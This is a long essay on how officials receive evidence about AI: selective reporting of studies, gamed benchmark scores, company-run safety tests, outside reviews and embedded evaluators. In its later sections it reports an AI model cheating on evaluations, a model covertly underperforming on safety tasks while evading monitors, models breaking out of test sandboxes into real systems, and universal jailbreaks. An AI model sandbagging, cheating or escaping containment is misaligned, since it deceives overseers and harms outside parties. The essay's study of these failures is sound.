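The policymakers in the model never ask what the propagandist left out. Suppose instead that the policymaker in the worked example knows that 40 studies exist and that the propagandist forwards every study unfavourable to B. If B were worse, he would have had about 20 to send her, but he has sent only ten. Once she takes the 30 missing studies into account, Bayes' rule gives her odds of about 380 to 1 in favour of B, from the same ten studies that had misled her. She can do this only if she knows how many studies there were.

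Research on real officials gives mixed results. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, ran experiments with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank in which policymakers, practitioners and researchers read the results of studies of development programmes. Participants changed their minds more in response to good news and paid relatively little attention to confidence intervals, which show how uncertain a result is. People who read that way would give small studies too much weight, which would help a propagandist. Brazilian mayors did better in experiments by Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, reported in *How Research Affects Policy*. The mayors revised their beliefs when they learned research findings, and they valued larger studies more.

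*Persuasion Bias in Science* describes a laboratory game in which one player, the researcher, could manipulate which subjects entered a study, and another player decided whether to approve the result. In theory, being able to manipulate the study should sometimes hurt the researcher, but in the game he always gained from it. This suggests that the players judging his results did not discount them enough.

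The model also lets a policymaker count the same study twice, once from the scientist and again from the propagandist. If she hears about all 40 studies and then hears the ten bad ones again, her odds fall from 3,000 to 1 to about 7 to 1. Weatherall and colleagues defend this double counting by arguing that repetition does make evidence more persuasive. When they ran the model without it, the propagandist was weaker but the pattern stayed the same. In the ten-trial example, removing the double counting lowers the share of the field she must hear from, from 79% to 44%.

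The policymakers also don't learn whom to trust. In an earlier paper, *The Problem of Intransigently Biased Agents*, Holman and Bruner modeled doctors who receive skewed results from a drug company. When the doctors had to take every source equally seriously, a strongly biased company could stop almost all of them from prescribing the better drug. When each doctor could give less weight to sources whose results were statistically unlikely given the doctor's own beliefs, the doctors chose the better drug 80% of the time, though they caught subtle bias less easily than crude bias.

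That is encouraging, but the test compares a source with what the listener already believes. A policymaker who starts out doubting B, as all policymakers do in Weatherall and colleagues' model, may find the propagandist's studies unsurprising and the honest scientists suspicious.

### Selecting the scientists

An interested party can also choose which researchers to support. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) illustrates this with drugs for irregular heartbeat. By the late 1970s cardiologists disagreed about how to test them. A Harvard group led by Bernard Lown measured whether patients survived, which took years. Others, including Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle, measured whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded the faster method. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies,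 the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth held the same views before he worked with industry, but with its money he published a great deal and became influential.

In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs increased deaths. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands. On this account, nobody had to falsify a result or change an opinion for money.

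Holman and Bruner simulated industry funding among 20 researchers whose methods differ slightly in how much they favour a drug that is worse than no treatment. Industry pays for extra trials by researchers whose methods favour the drug, and newcomers tend to learn their methods from the most productive researchers. Even modest industry funding made the field much less likely to reach the right answer. Public money made things worse when the funder rewarded productivity, because industry funding had already made the researchers it supported more productive. It helped when the funder instead ignored industry-funded work in judging applicants.

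Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, objected that the simulated industry knows in advance which methods will suit it. They replaced it with one that has to learn this by funding scientists and watching what they find, and it could still lead the field to the wrong conclusion. They also doubted that a public funder could reliably tell which work industry had paid for. In their simulations, a second funder that chose projects at random made it harder for the industry to mislead the field, and they suggested considering lotteries among proposals that pass a quality check.

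### What would protect policymakers

Large studies leave a propagandist little to select from. Weatherall and colleagues recommend that funders pay for a few large studies rather than many small ones, and that universities give researchers more credit for a strong study that finds nothing than for several weak ones with exciting results. Where large studies are impractical, scientists could pool their small ones before publishing. In AI research, running an automated test on a model 1,000 times is fairly cheap, but recruiting 1,000 people for a study of how they use it is expensive.

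The model also supports registering studies in advance, although Weatherall and colleagues do not discuss it. Researchers would enter each study in a public register before collecting data, stating its planned size and what it will measure, and would post the result there whatever it was. If a sponsor ran 1,000 tiny studies and published 450, the register would show that 550 were missing. Even without those results, the policymaker would know how many studies had been run, which is what she needed to know to avoid being misled by the ten she received. Registration would not stop anyone from quoting selectively, but an official or an opponent could look up the rest.

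Large, registered trials can still mislead when a field measures the wrong thing. Companies could have registered large trials of the heart drugs and published every result, and the drugs would still have looked good if the trials had measured only heartbeat. Correcting that impression required someone to pay for a trial that counted deaths.

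## Published scores for what AI systems can do

Companies usually publish test scores when they release an AI model. Most come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. These scores are the claims about AI capabilities that officials see most often. A company can usually get a flattering score without inventing one, because the result depends on who wrote the test, how the company ran it and which attempts it published.

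### The path of one score

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems that can take specialists hours or days. Earlier models had solved less than 2%. The first International AI Safety Report, published the next month, included a late note from its chair about o3's test results, although the public could not use the model until April.

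OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath test, an arrangement Fortune (2025) called "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". Epoch AI, the research institute that built the test, gave the details in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems, and it had the solutions to all but a planned set of 50. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement and received it only ahead of the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about the arrangement. According to the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the first four versions of Epoch's paper did not mention the company.

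None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. But people who read about the 25% in December did not know that the company owned the questions and had most of the answers. The 50 held-back solutions allow a check, since a model that had learned the other answers should do worse on those 50. However, a model that can solve 25% of such problems could score from about 13% to 37% on 50 of them by luck, so the check would detect only a large unfair advantage.

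In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10%. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse 2025) reported that the gap between this score and the one OpenAI had announced in December led people to question OpenAI's claim. OpenAI had said in December that its figure came from running the model with an unusually large amount of computing power. Epoch added that OpenAI might have used better supporting software, and that the two runs used different sets of problems, 180 in one and 290 in the other. Computing power could also make a large difference on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning run by ARC Prize, where the December version of o3 scored 76% within the test's computing limits and 88% without them. OpenAI later confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the December version.

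### Marking, choice of test and training on the questions

Changing how a test is marked can move a model's score as much as changing the model. In April 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis started accepting multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A", and its overall score for Scout, one of Meta's new Llama 4 models, rose from 36 to 43. Maverick, the larger Llama 4 model, gained one point.

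Maverick's 50 was close to the top score of 53, but the choice of test worked in its favor. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) also reported a test of how well models follow long stories. On texts of 120,000 tokens (word fragments), Maverick scored 28.1% and Scout 15.6%, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%. Meta had advertised that Maverick could handle a million tokens and Scout ten million.

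Training a model on the test questions is a cruder way to raise its score. It can happen by accident, because developers gather training text from the web, where people post test questions and answers. The model then recalls answers it could not have worked out, which raises its score without improving its ability. Outsiders can rarely prove this without seeing the training data.

### The best of 27

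Chatbot Arena, the most closely watched public ranking of AI models in 2025, was supposed to be hard to game because visitors write the questions, which leaves no fixed test to memorise. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. LMArena, the organisation behind the site, converts the votes into scores similar to chess ratings.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that a few companies had an advantage on the leaderboard. Their data, combined from several sources, covered 2 million votes, 243 models and 42 providers from January 2024 to April 2025. To find unreleased models, they also collected 5,800 match-ups between January and March 2025 and recorded how the models identified themselves. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4 and ten from Google, but none from a university.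 A company could test many variants and publish only the one with the best score.

Several members of the team work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They disclose this, and say they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer match-ups than rival models.

Trying many variants raises the published score even if all of them are equally good. Each measured score is the variant's true level plus random error from a limited number of votes. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of 27 will lie, on average, 2.0 standard deviations above the true level. (A standard deviation is the typical size of the error.)

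The size of the error follows from the number of votes. Between evenly matched models, one percentage point of win rate is worth about 7 points on the Arena scale. After 1,000 votes, the standard deviation of a win rate is about 1.6 percentage points, or 11 points of score. The gain from luck alone is then:

| Equally good variants tried | Standard deviations above true level | Points gained, 1,000 votes each | Points gained, 2,000 votes each | Points gained, 3,000 votes each |
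|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 12 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 16 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 17 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a small Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

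LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so their scores were not meaningfully different. That is true, but a company that can choose which of two noisy scores to publish still benefits from the noise, because it can pick the higher one.

LMArena's objection to the size of the effect is stronger. The paper's simulation gave a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. The gain grows with the number of variants, so the two figures can't both be right for the same spread of scores. LMArena pointed out that the paper's team chose the spread themselves instead of taking it from Arena data. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table.

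It also argued that the purpose of a good benchmark is to help choose the best variant. Variants differ in quality, so some of the gain from choosing the best one is usually real. If the true differences between 27 variants were as large as the random error after 1,000 votes, the winner would score about 31 points above the average variant, and about half of that lead would be real.

The inflation due to luck shrinks as new votes arrive, as LMArena said. It promised to mark a company's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel. For the best of 27 equally good variants with 2,000 votes each, those fresh votes would cut the inflation from 16 points to about 8. But companies announce their scores on release day, when the inflation is greatest, and a press release or briefing that quotes a score will not change when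 the leaderboard does.

LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit variants if there was capacity, and that Cohere had tested nine since January 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. This answers the charge of favouritism fairly well, although a university with only one model cannot test several variants and choose the best.

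The companies also received the prompts that visitors typed. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, and found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word the next month. To test whether this data helps, they trained three versions of a small model with different shares of Arena material. On 500 difficult Arena prompts, the version with none beat a rival model 23.5% of the time, and the version with 70% beat it 49.9% of the time. The two scored almost the same on a general knowledge test (66.5% and 65.9%), so the training had improved the model's results with this kind of judge and little else. LMArena objected that an AI model, not people, had judged the answers to the 500 prompts. The experiment shows that a company could tune a model to the Arena, but not how much any company gained.

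### Llama 4's second place

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and advertised a score of 1417 for Maverick, second on LMArena's leaderboard. Meta said in the fine print that the score came from an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), this did not explicitly break LMArena's rules, but LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized". The researcher Simon Willison, who had been impressed by the ranking, said, "I can't even use the model that they got a high score on."

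LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's match-ups, in which it gave long, heavily formatted answers full of emoticons. When LMArena adjusted for style, the model fell from second to fifth. The version the public could download ranked 32nd. Picking the luckiest of 27 variants could not produce a gap that large, so substituting a different model probably raised Meta's headline ranking far more than the private trials did.

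Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a rumour that the company had trained on test questions. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He did not say that anyone had trained on the tests. LeCun was leaving on bad terms and had said he had little to do with the Llama models after the first, so he is an imperfect witness, but his account fits what Meta had admitted in the fine print.

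### Errors in the test itself

Scores can also be wrong when nobody is trying to improve them. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human checks, the figure was 42%. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records that Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12 on 12 June. In the hardest tier, 19 of the original 50 problems had errors.

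A wrong entry in the answer key penalises a model that solves the problem correctly, so many older scores on FrontierMath, perhaps including o3's, were probably too low. Epoch found the errors itself, published the count and kept the old version online, which suggests an honest mistake. But the test had been in use for about 19 months by then. Because the problems were secret, other developers couldn't train on them, but most mathematicians also had no chance to notice that some had errors.

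### Checking Anthropic's hacking claims

In April 2026 Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was a leap forward in finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. It released the model only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software first. The claim was a warning that also advertised the model, and most people could not test it. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quoted a sceptic who also complained that the claim could not be tested and thought it "smells overhyped".

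Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published in June, separated the two skills. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had argued that the two models were equally good. Epoch explained that they looked equal because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview and because both models were already near the top score on several older benchmarks.

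Epoch was less sure about Mythos Preview's ability to find weaknesses. Across 21 large organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for the search, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Its lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than previous tools.

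This is a good example of outside checking because Epoch confirmed half of the claim and left the other half open. The check was not fully independent, since Epoch took some scores from the companies' own documents and one of the benchmarks behind the jump was Anthropic's. Other scores came from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had run its own tests of the model. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Epoch has also received money from OpenAI for FrontierMath, so its support for a claim by OpenAI's rival deserves some extra weight.

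### When a false claim breaks the law

US regulators have taken action against companies for false claims about AI, mostly in simple cases. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, announced a settlement with Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent tests had found 53% accuracy on general text, barely better than chance. In another case, DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 over its "robot lawyer", which the FTC said the company had never tested against a human lawyer.

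In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay $400,000 in total to settle Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charges that they had overstated their use of AI. A year later the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors of more than $42 million. They alleged that he had claimed the app used AI to complete purchases when contract workers were completing them by hand.

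All these cases depended on statements the agencies could show were false or unsupported. Meta's score of 1417 would be much harder to prosecute, because a model did earn it and Meta had disclosed in small print which one. The agencies also look for harm to customers or investors, rather than to officials who rely on a misleading benchmark when drafting rules.

### Protecting a score

The usual way to prevent models from being trained on test questions is to keep the questions secret. FrontierMath keeps all but twelve of its problems private. But to test a model that runs only on its developer's computers, the tester has to send the questions there, so they become less secret over time unless the developer agrees not to keep them. Secrecy also makes errors in the questions harder to find, which is a reason to let a few outside specialists audit them under a promise of confidentiality.

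Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to permanently publish every variant's score and to limit each company to a fixed number of private tests, perhaps three at a time. The number of attempts is useful even without the scores, because a reader who knows that a company tried 27 variants, each with 2,000 votes, can treat up to 16 points of the winner's score as possible luck. Advance registration of studies works in a similar way.

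Independent reruns revealed the difference between the two versions of Maverick and the gap between OpenAI's o3 score and Epoch's. They work only if the tester can get the released model and publishes the test conditions. Epoch publishes the exact prompt it uses for FrontierMath and its limit of a million tokens per problem, so that others can see what its score measures. Disclosing who funds a test also helps, and AI developers can still be among the funders. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that the organisers of another mathematics test took unrestricted donations from AI developers, including Anthropic, which did not enter a model.

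Some AI results can be checked without trusting whoever reports them. If a model reports a flaw in a program, it can supply an exploit that anyone with a copy of the program can run. Mathematical proofs can be checked even more strictly. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. About 45% of them came with proof code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof (Xena Project, 2026, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*). Readers of those proofs need not trust OpenAI or the model, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the one in the manuscript. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*).

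Proof code does not show how often the model fails. In *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, which means it made progress on roughly one in eleven. Officials need that rate as well as the proofs to judge how capable the model is, and only the company can supply it.

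## Safety tests run by the company being judged

A high score in mathematics helps sell a model, but a high score on a test of whether it can help attackers break into a hospital's network may delay its release. A developer therefore has reason to want high benchmark scores and low danger scores, and it usually runs both kinds of test itself.

### From a test to a legal duty

Safety tests check whether a model can do something dangerous or tends to misbehave, for instance by deceiving the people it works for. Many leading developers have written a safety framework, a policy that sets danger thresholds and describes the safeguards the company will add if a model reaches one. They summarise their test results in each model's system card. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it makes its case for how much danger its models pose.

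Legislators have since built on these documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes two examples. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. In the European Union, developers can show they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires a framework that meets set criteria. SB 53 also requires developers to send regulators quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. But neither SB 53 nor the code specifies what a company must disclose about those models, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026). The summaries give officials a company's own account of its tests, judged against thresholds the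 company wrote.

A high score on a test for dangerous capabilities can delay a company's model. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal tests found significant progress in coding and cybersecurity. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that the model had crossed OpenAI's "critical" threshold. A rival with an equally capable model and a weaker test could have carried on, so every developer has some reason to test less rigorously. OpenAI nevertheless ran the tests and reported what it found.

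Anthropic has also published information that made it look bad. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed in the report that the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. The Next Web covered this in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A company trying to hide every failure would have left that out. Even so, the public learned of the gap about four months after it closed, from the company responsible for it.

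### Thresholds that a test cannot cross

Stelling and colleagues compared the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. They scored each on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and published a quotation and their reasoning for all 780 scores. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

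All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with nothing to measure. Companies also avoided firm commitments about what they would do at the most important moments, writing, for example, that they "may consider" pausing development. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

These figures are based on written policies, so a careful company with a thin policy would score badly, and a careless one could score well by promising things it never does. The scoring criteria also came from an earlier proposal led by a member of the team, and other experts might have weighted them differently. But the finding about vague thresholds doesn't depend on the weights, since anyone can check it by reading the policies.

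A vague threshold makes even an honest test nearly useless as evidence, because no result can show that the model has crossed it. SB 53 may make this worse, because if the state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, the company's lawyers will prefer vague thresholds that are hard to break.

Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's August report lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous risk report. Nathan Calvin, a critic who works on AI safety, has accused the company of dropping its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot show that the risk is under control. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Thresholds written before anyone understood a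 danger may well need rewriting. But Stelling and colleagues complain that companies often revise them without logging the changes and the reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether a revision strengthens or weakens the policy.

### How a test finds too little

Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. A company that reports the average success rate will publish 5%, but a criminal who can try 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Extra computing power can also raise scores, as it did for OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI. A company may spend much more on the benchmarks it advertises than on its danger tests, and readers can't tell unless it publishes the conditions of both.

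Rare behaviour is easy to miss in a short testing period. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, a tester who stopped after five runs would have a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If a model did something harmful once in 1,000 runs, testers would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

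The models themselves can distort results in either direction. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, caught OpenAI's GPT-5 cheating many times during a pre-release evaluation, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Cheating tends to make a model look more capable than it is. In November 2026 OpenAI reported the opposite problem in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented matched coding tasks as safety research, and about 16% when it presented them as capabilities research. The model did not say it was holding back, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. Developers increasingly use their own models to do safety research, so a weak or reassuring result can now appear without anyone at the company intending it.

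Anthropic acknowledges some of this uncertainty in its August report, listing among the limitations that its models might have stronger hidden abilities, and recognise tests more often, than it believes. For GPT-5, METR handled the problem partly by having an AI system review the model's reasoning, and partly by asking OpenAI to answer a checklist about how it had trained and tested the model. The answers raised METR's confidence in its results, but they were reliable only if OpenAI was truthful.

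### A right answer from poor evidence

A company can also draw a conclusion that its results don't support. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) reviewed that section and judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people answer such surveys unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

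METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of what people had learned after the model's release, including the results of METR's own tests and the fact that no one had publicly reported the model automating a key field. METR then published two versions of its review, one of the report as first received and one that allowed for the corrections it expected Anthropic to make. Without the first version, readers might never have known that the original argument had failed.

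The distinction matters to regulators because they will see the same kind of argument about the next model before anyone outside the company has had months to use it.

### METR's reviews of the August report

On 20 October 2026 METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had made a layered case that its models probably lacked strong hidden abilities, that their known faults would do little harm, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm from any remaining problems.

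The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The low rating therefore depends mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and that reason will weaken as models improve.

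The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one. Because of those examples, they thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since describing how monitoring fails can help someone defeat it. The omission still gave the public a more flattering picture of the monitoring than the reviewers had.

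Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither. After Anthropic commented, Jurkovic and colleagues changed only minor wording and some of their methodology. They described their review as relatively lightweight because it relied only on the internal report.

Two weeks later METR reviewed another part of the same report, this time with much more access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public report had stated that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version, which put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor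 of 2 overall", though Anthropic thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. The public sentence was true, but it conveyed more certainty than the company had. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

On the same day, METR published its own study of the speed-up, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to take METR's word for what it showed. The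 October review, by contrast, lost nothing to redaction, but it drew on a single document, and a company will want to redact more when an evaluator sees more.

### Government testers

A government institute can test a model without the company choosing or paying the testers. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the UK institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, access to unreleased versions of their safety filters. The government testers found ways around the filters, including universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards on almost any request. Their findings helped strengthen the filters. But the companies could have refused to give them access.

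The obvious security objection to outside testing is the nine runs that affected real people. The UK institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time, but has since stopped doing so. Private testers have made similar mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into outside systems during tests built by one partner firm. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Keeping outsiders away would not have prevented failures in developers' own tests, such as when OpenAI's models got around restrictions on internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

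Outside scrutiny also helped Anthropic find its fourth case. The company had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 test transcripts, but the agent missed some from tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed the overlooked transcripts while gathering files to share with METR.

### Auditors whom the company hires

AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Their voluntary pledges include working with independent external auditors or evaluators. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose their auditors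 before those standards are set.

An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its safety provisions. The EU's code of practice requires independent external evaluators to take part in testing.

Under both the Accord and the Illinois law, the company picks the auditor. Without bribing anyone, it could keep choosing the auditor whose honest methods find the fewest problems, as the makers of heart drugs did with cardiologists. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out criteria for independence, including that evaluators should not hold shares in Anthropic or depend on it financially. Such rules deal with an auditor's motives but still let the company choose the auditor. A regulator could choose the auditor instead, or draw names by lot from a qualified list, much as Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto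 suggested for research grants.

Audits are also limited by the weaknesses of what they check. If a company's framework is full of phrases like "may consider," confirming that the company followed it establishes very little.

### Evaluators inside the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, usually in the company's offices. Most outside testers have only been able to send questions to a model and read its answers. They can learn little from this about whether the company watches the AI agents it uses in its own research, or whether those agents can get around its controls.

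METR first tried the idea at Anthropic in March 2026, when one staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the company's systems for monitoring its agents and found several unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to rely on AI agents that were often unreliable for much of the analysis. These results show that inside access turns up things the company has missed, but a team of one or two on a short visit will also miss a lot.

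In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk teams. Under the terms quoted in Dmytro Syzov's Ukrainian news report on the agreement (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR can tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified. This is a clear improvement on the October review, which Anthropic could have blocked.

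Charnock, Williams and colleagues go further, proposing that evaluators stay continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. A company that refused them information would have to explain why. Serious problems that a company left unresolved would go to its board and, as the practice matures, to a government body.

Embedded evaluators will come across trade secrets, sometimes by accident, so the paper suggests supervising them, limiting what they can take off site and imposing a waiting period before they work for a rival. Embedded reviews also take up the time of busy staff on both sides, which standard contracts and a dedicated liaison could reduce. Security is arguably a reason to prefer embedding, because evaluators who work on the company's own machines need to keep less data elsewhere, where it could be stolen. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to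 its account for public models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they reached no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside from an audit, that METR has too few people for the job, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

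METR's record is mixed evidence on the charge that it is too close to Anthropic. It has criticised the company's reasoning sharply and in public, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. But it also endorsed Anthropic's overall conclusion in all three of the reviews described here, though Anthropic may have been right each time. The harder test of METR's independence will come when it thinks a risk is high and the company disagrees.

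Access also does not make a finding repeatable. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Another team could rerun a published test on a released model, but it would need the same internal access to repeat the six METR employees' work.

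Gyges's point about authority is the hardest to answer. Anthropic compared its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Anthropic made its commitment unilaterally and could withdraw it. A law could require developers to keep admitting evaluators, and it would also have to specify who appoints them.

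## Incident reports and incident databases

Evaluators inside a company try to find problems before those problems do damage. Once people are using a model, officials can also learn from incidents, which outsiders often witness. Most officials encounter this evidence as a rising count of AI incidents. But the count can rise even if harm does not, because it depends on what journalists cover and on what companies say about events that nobody else saw.

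### Three public records

Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story, to the AI Incident Database. Editors review it and file all the reports about one event under a single number. By mid-November 2026, the numbers on its home page had reached 1828.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an automated system that draws on a news feed processing more than 150,000 articles a day. One OpenAI model discards stories about AI that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. If articles about the same event get different labels, the event gets the most common one. The OECD does not independently verify the stories. On 3 December 2026 the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards.

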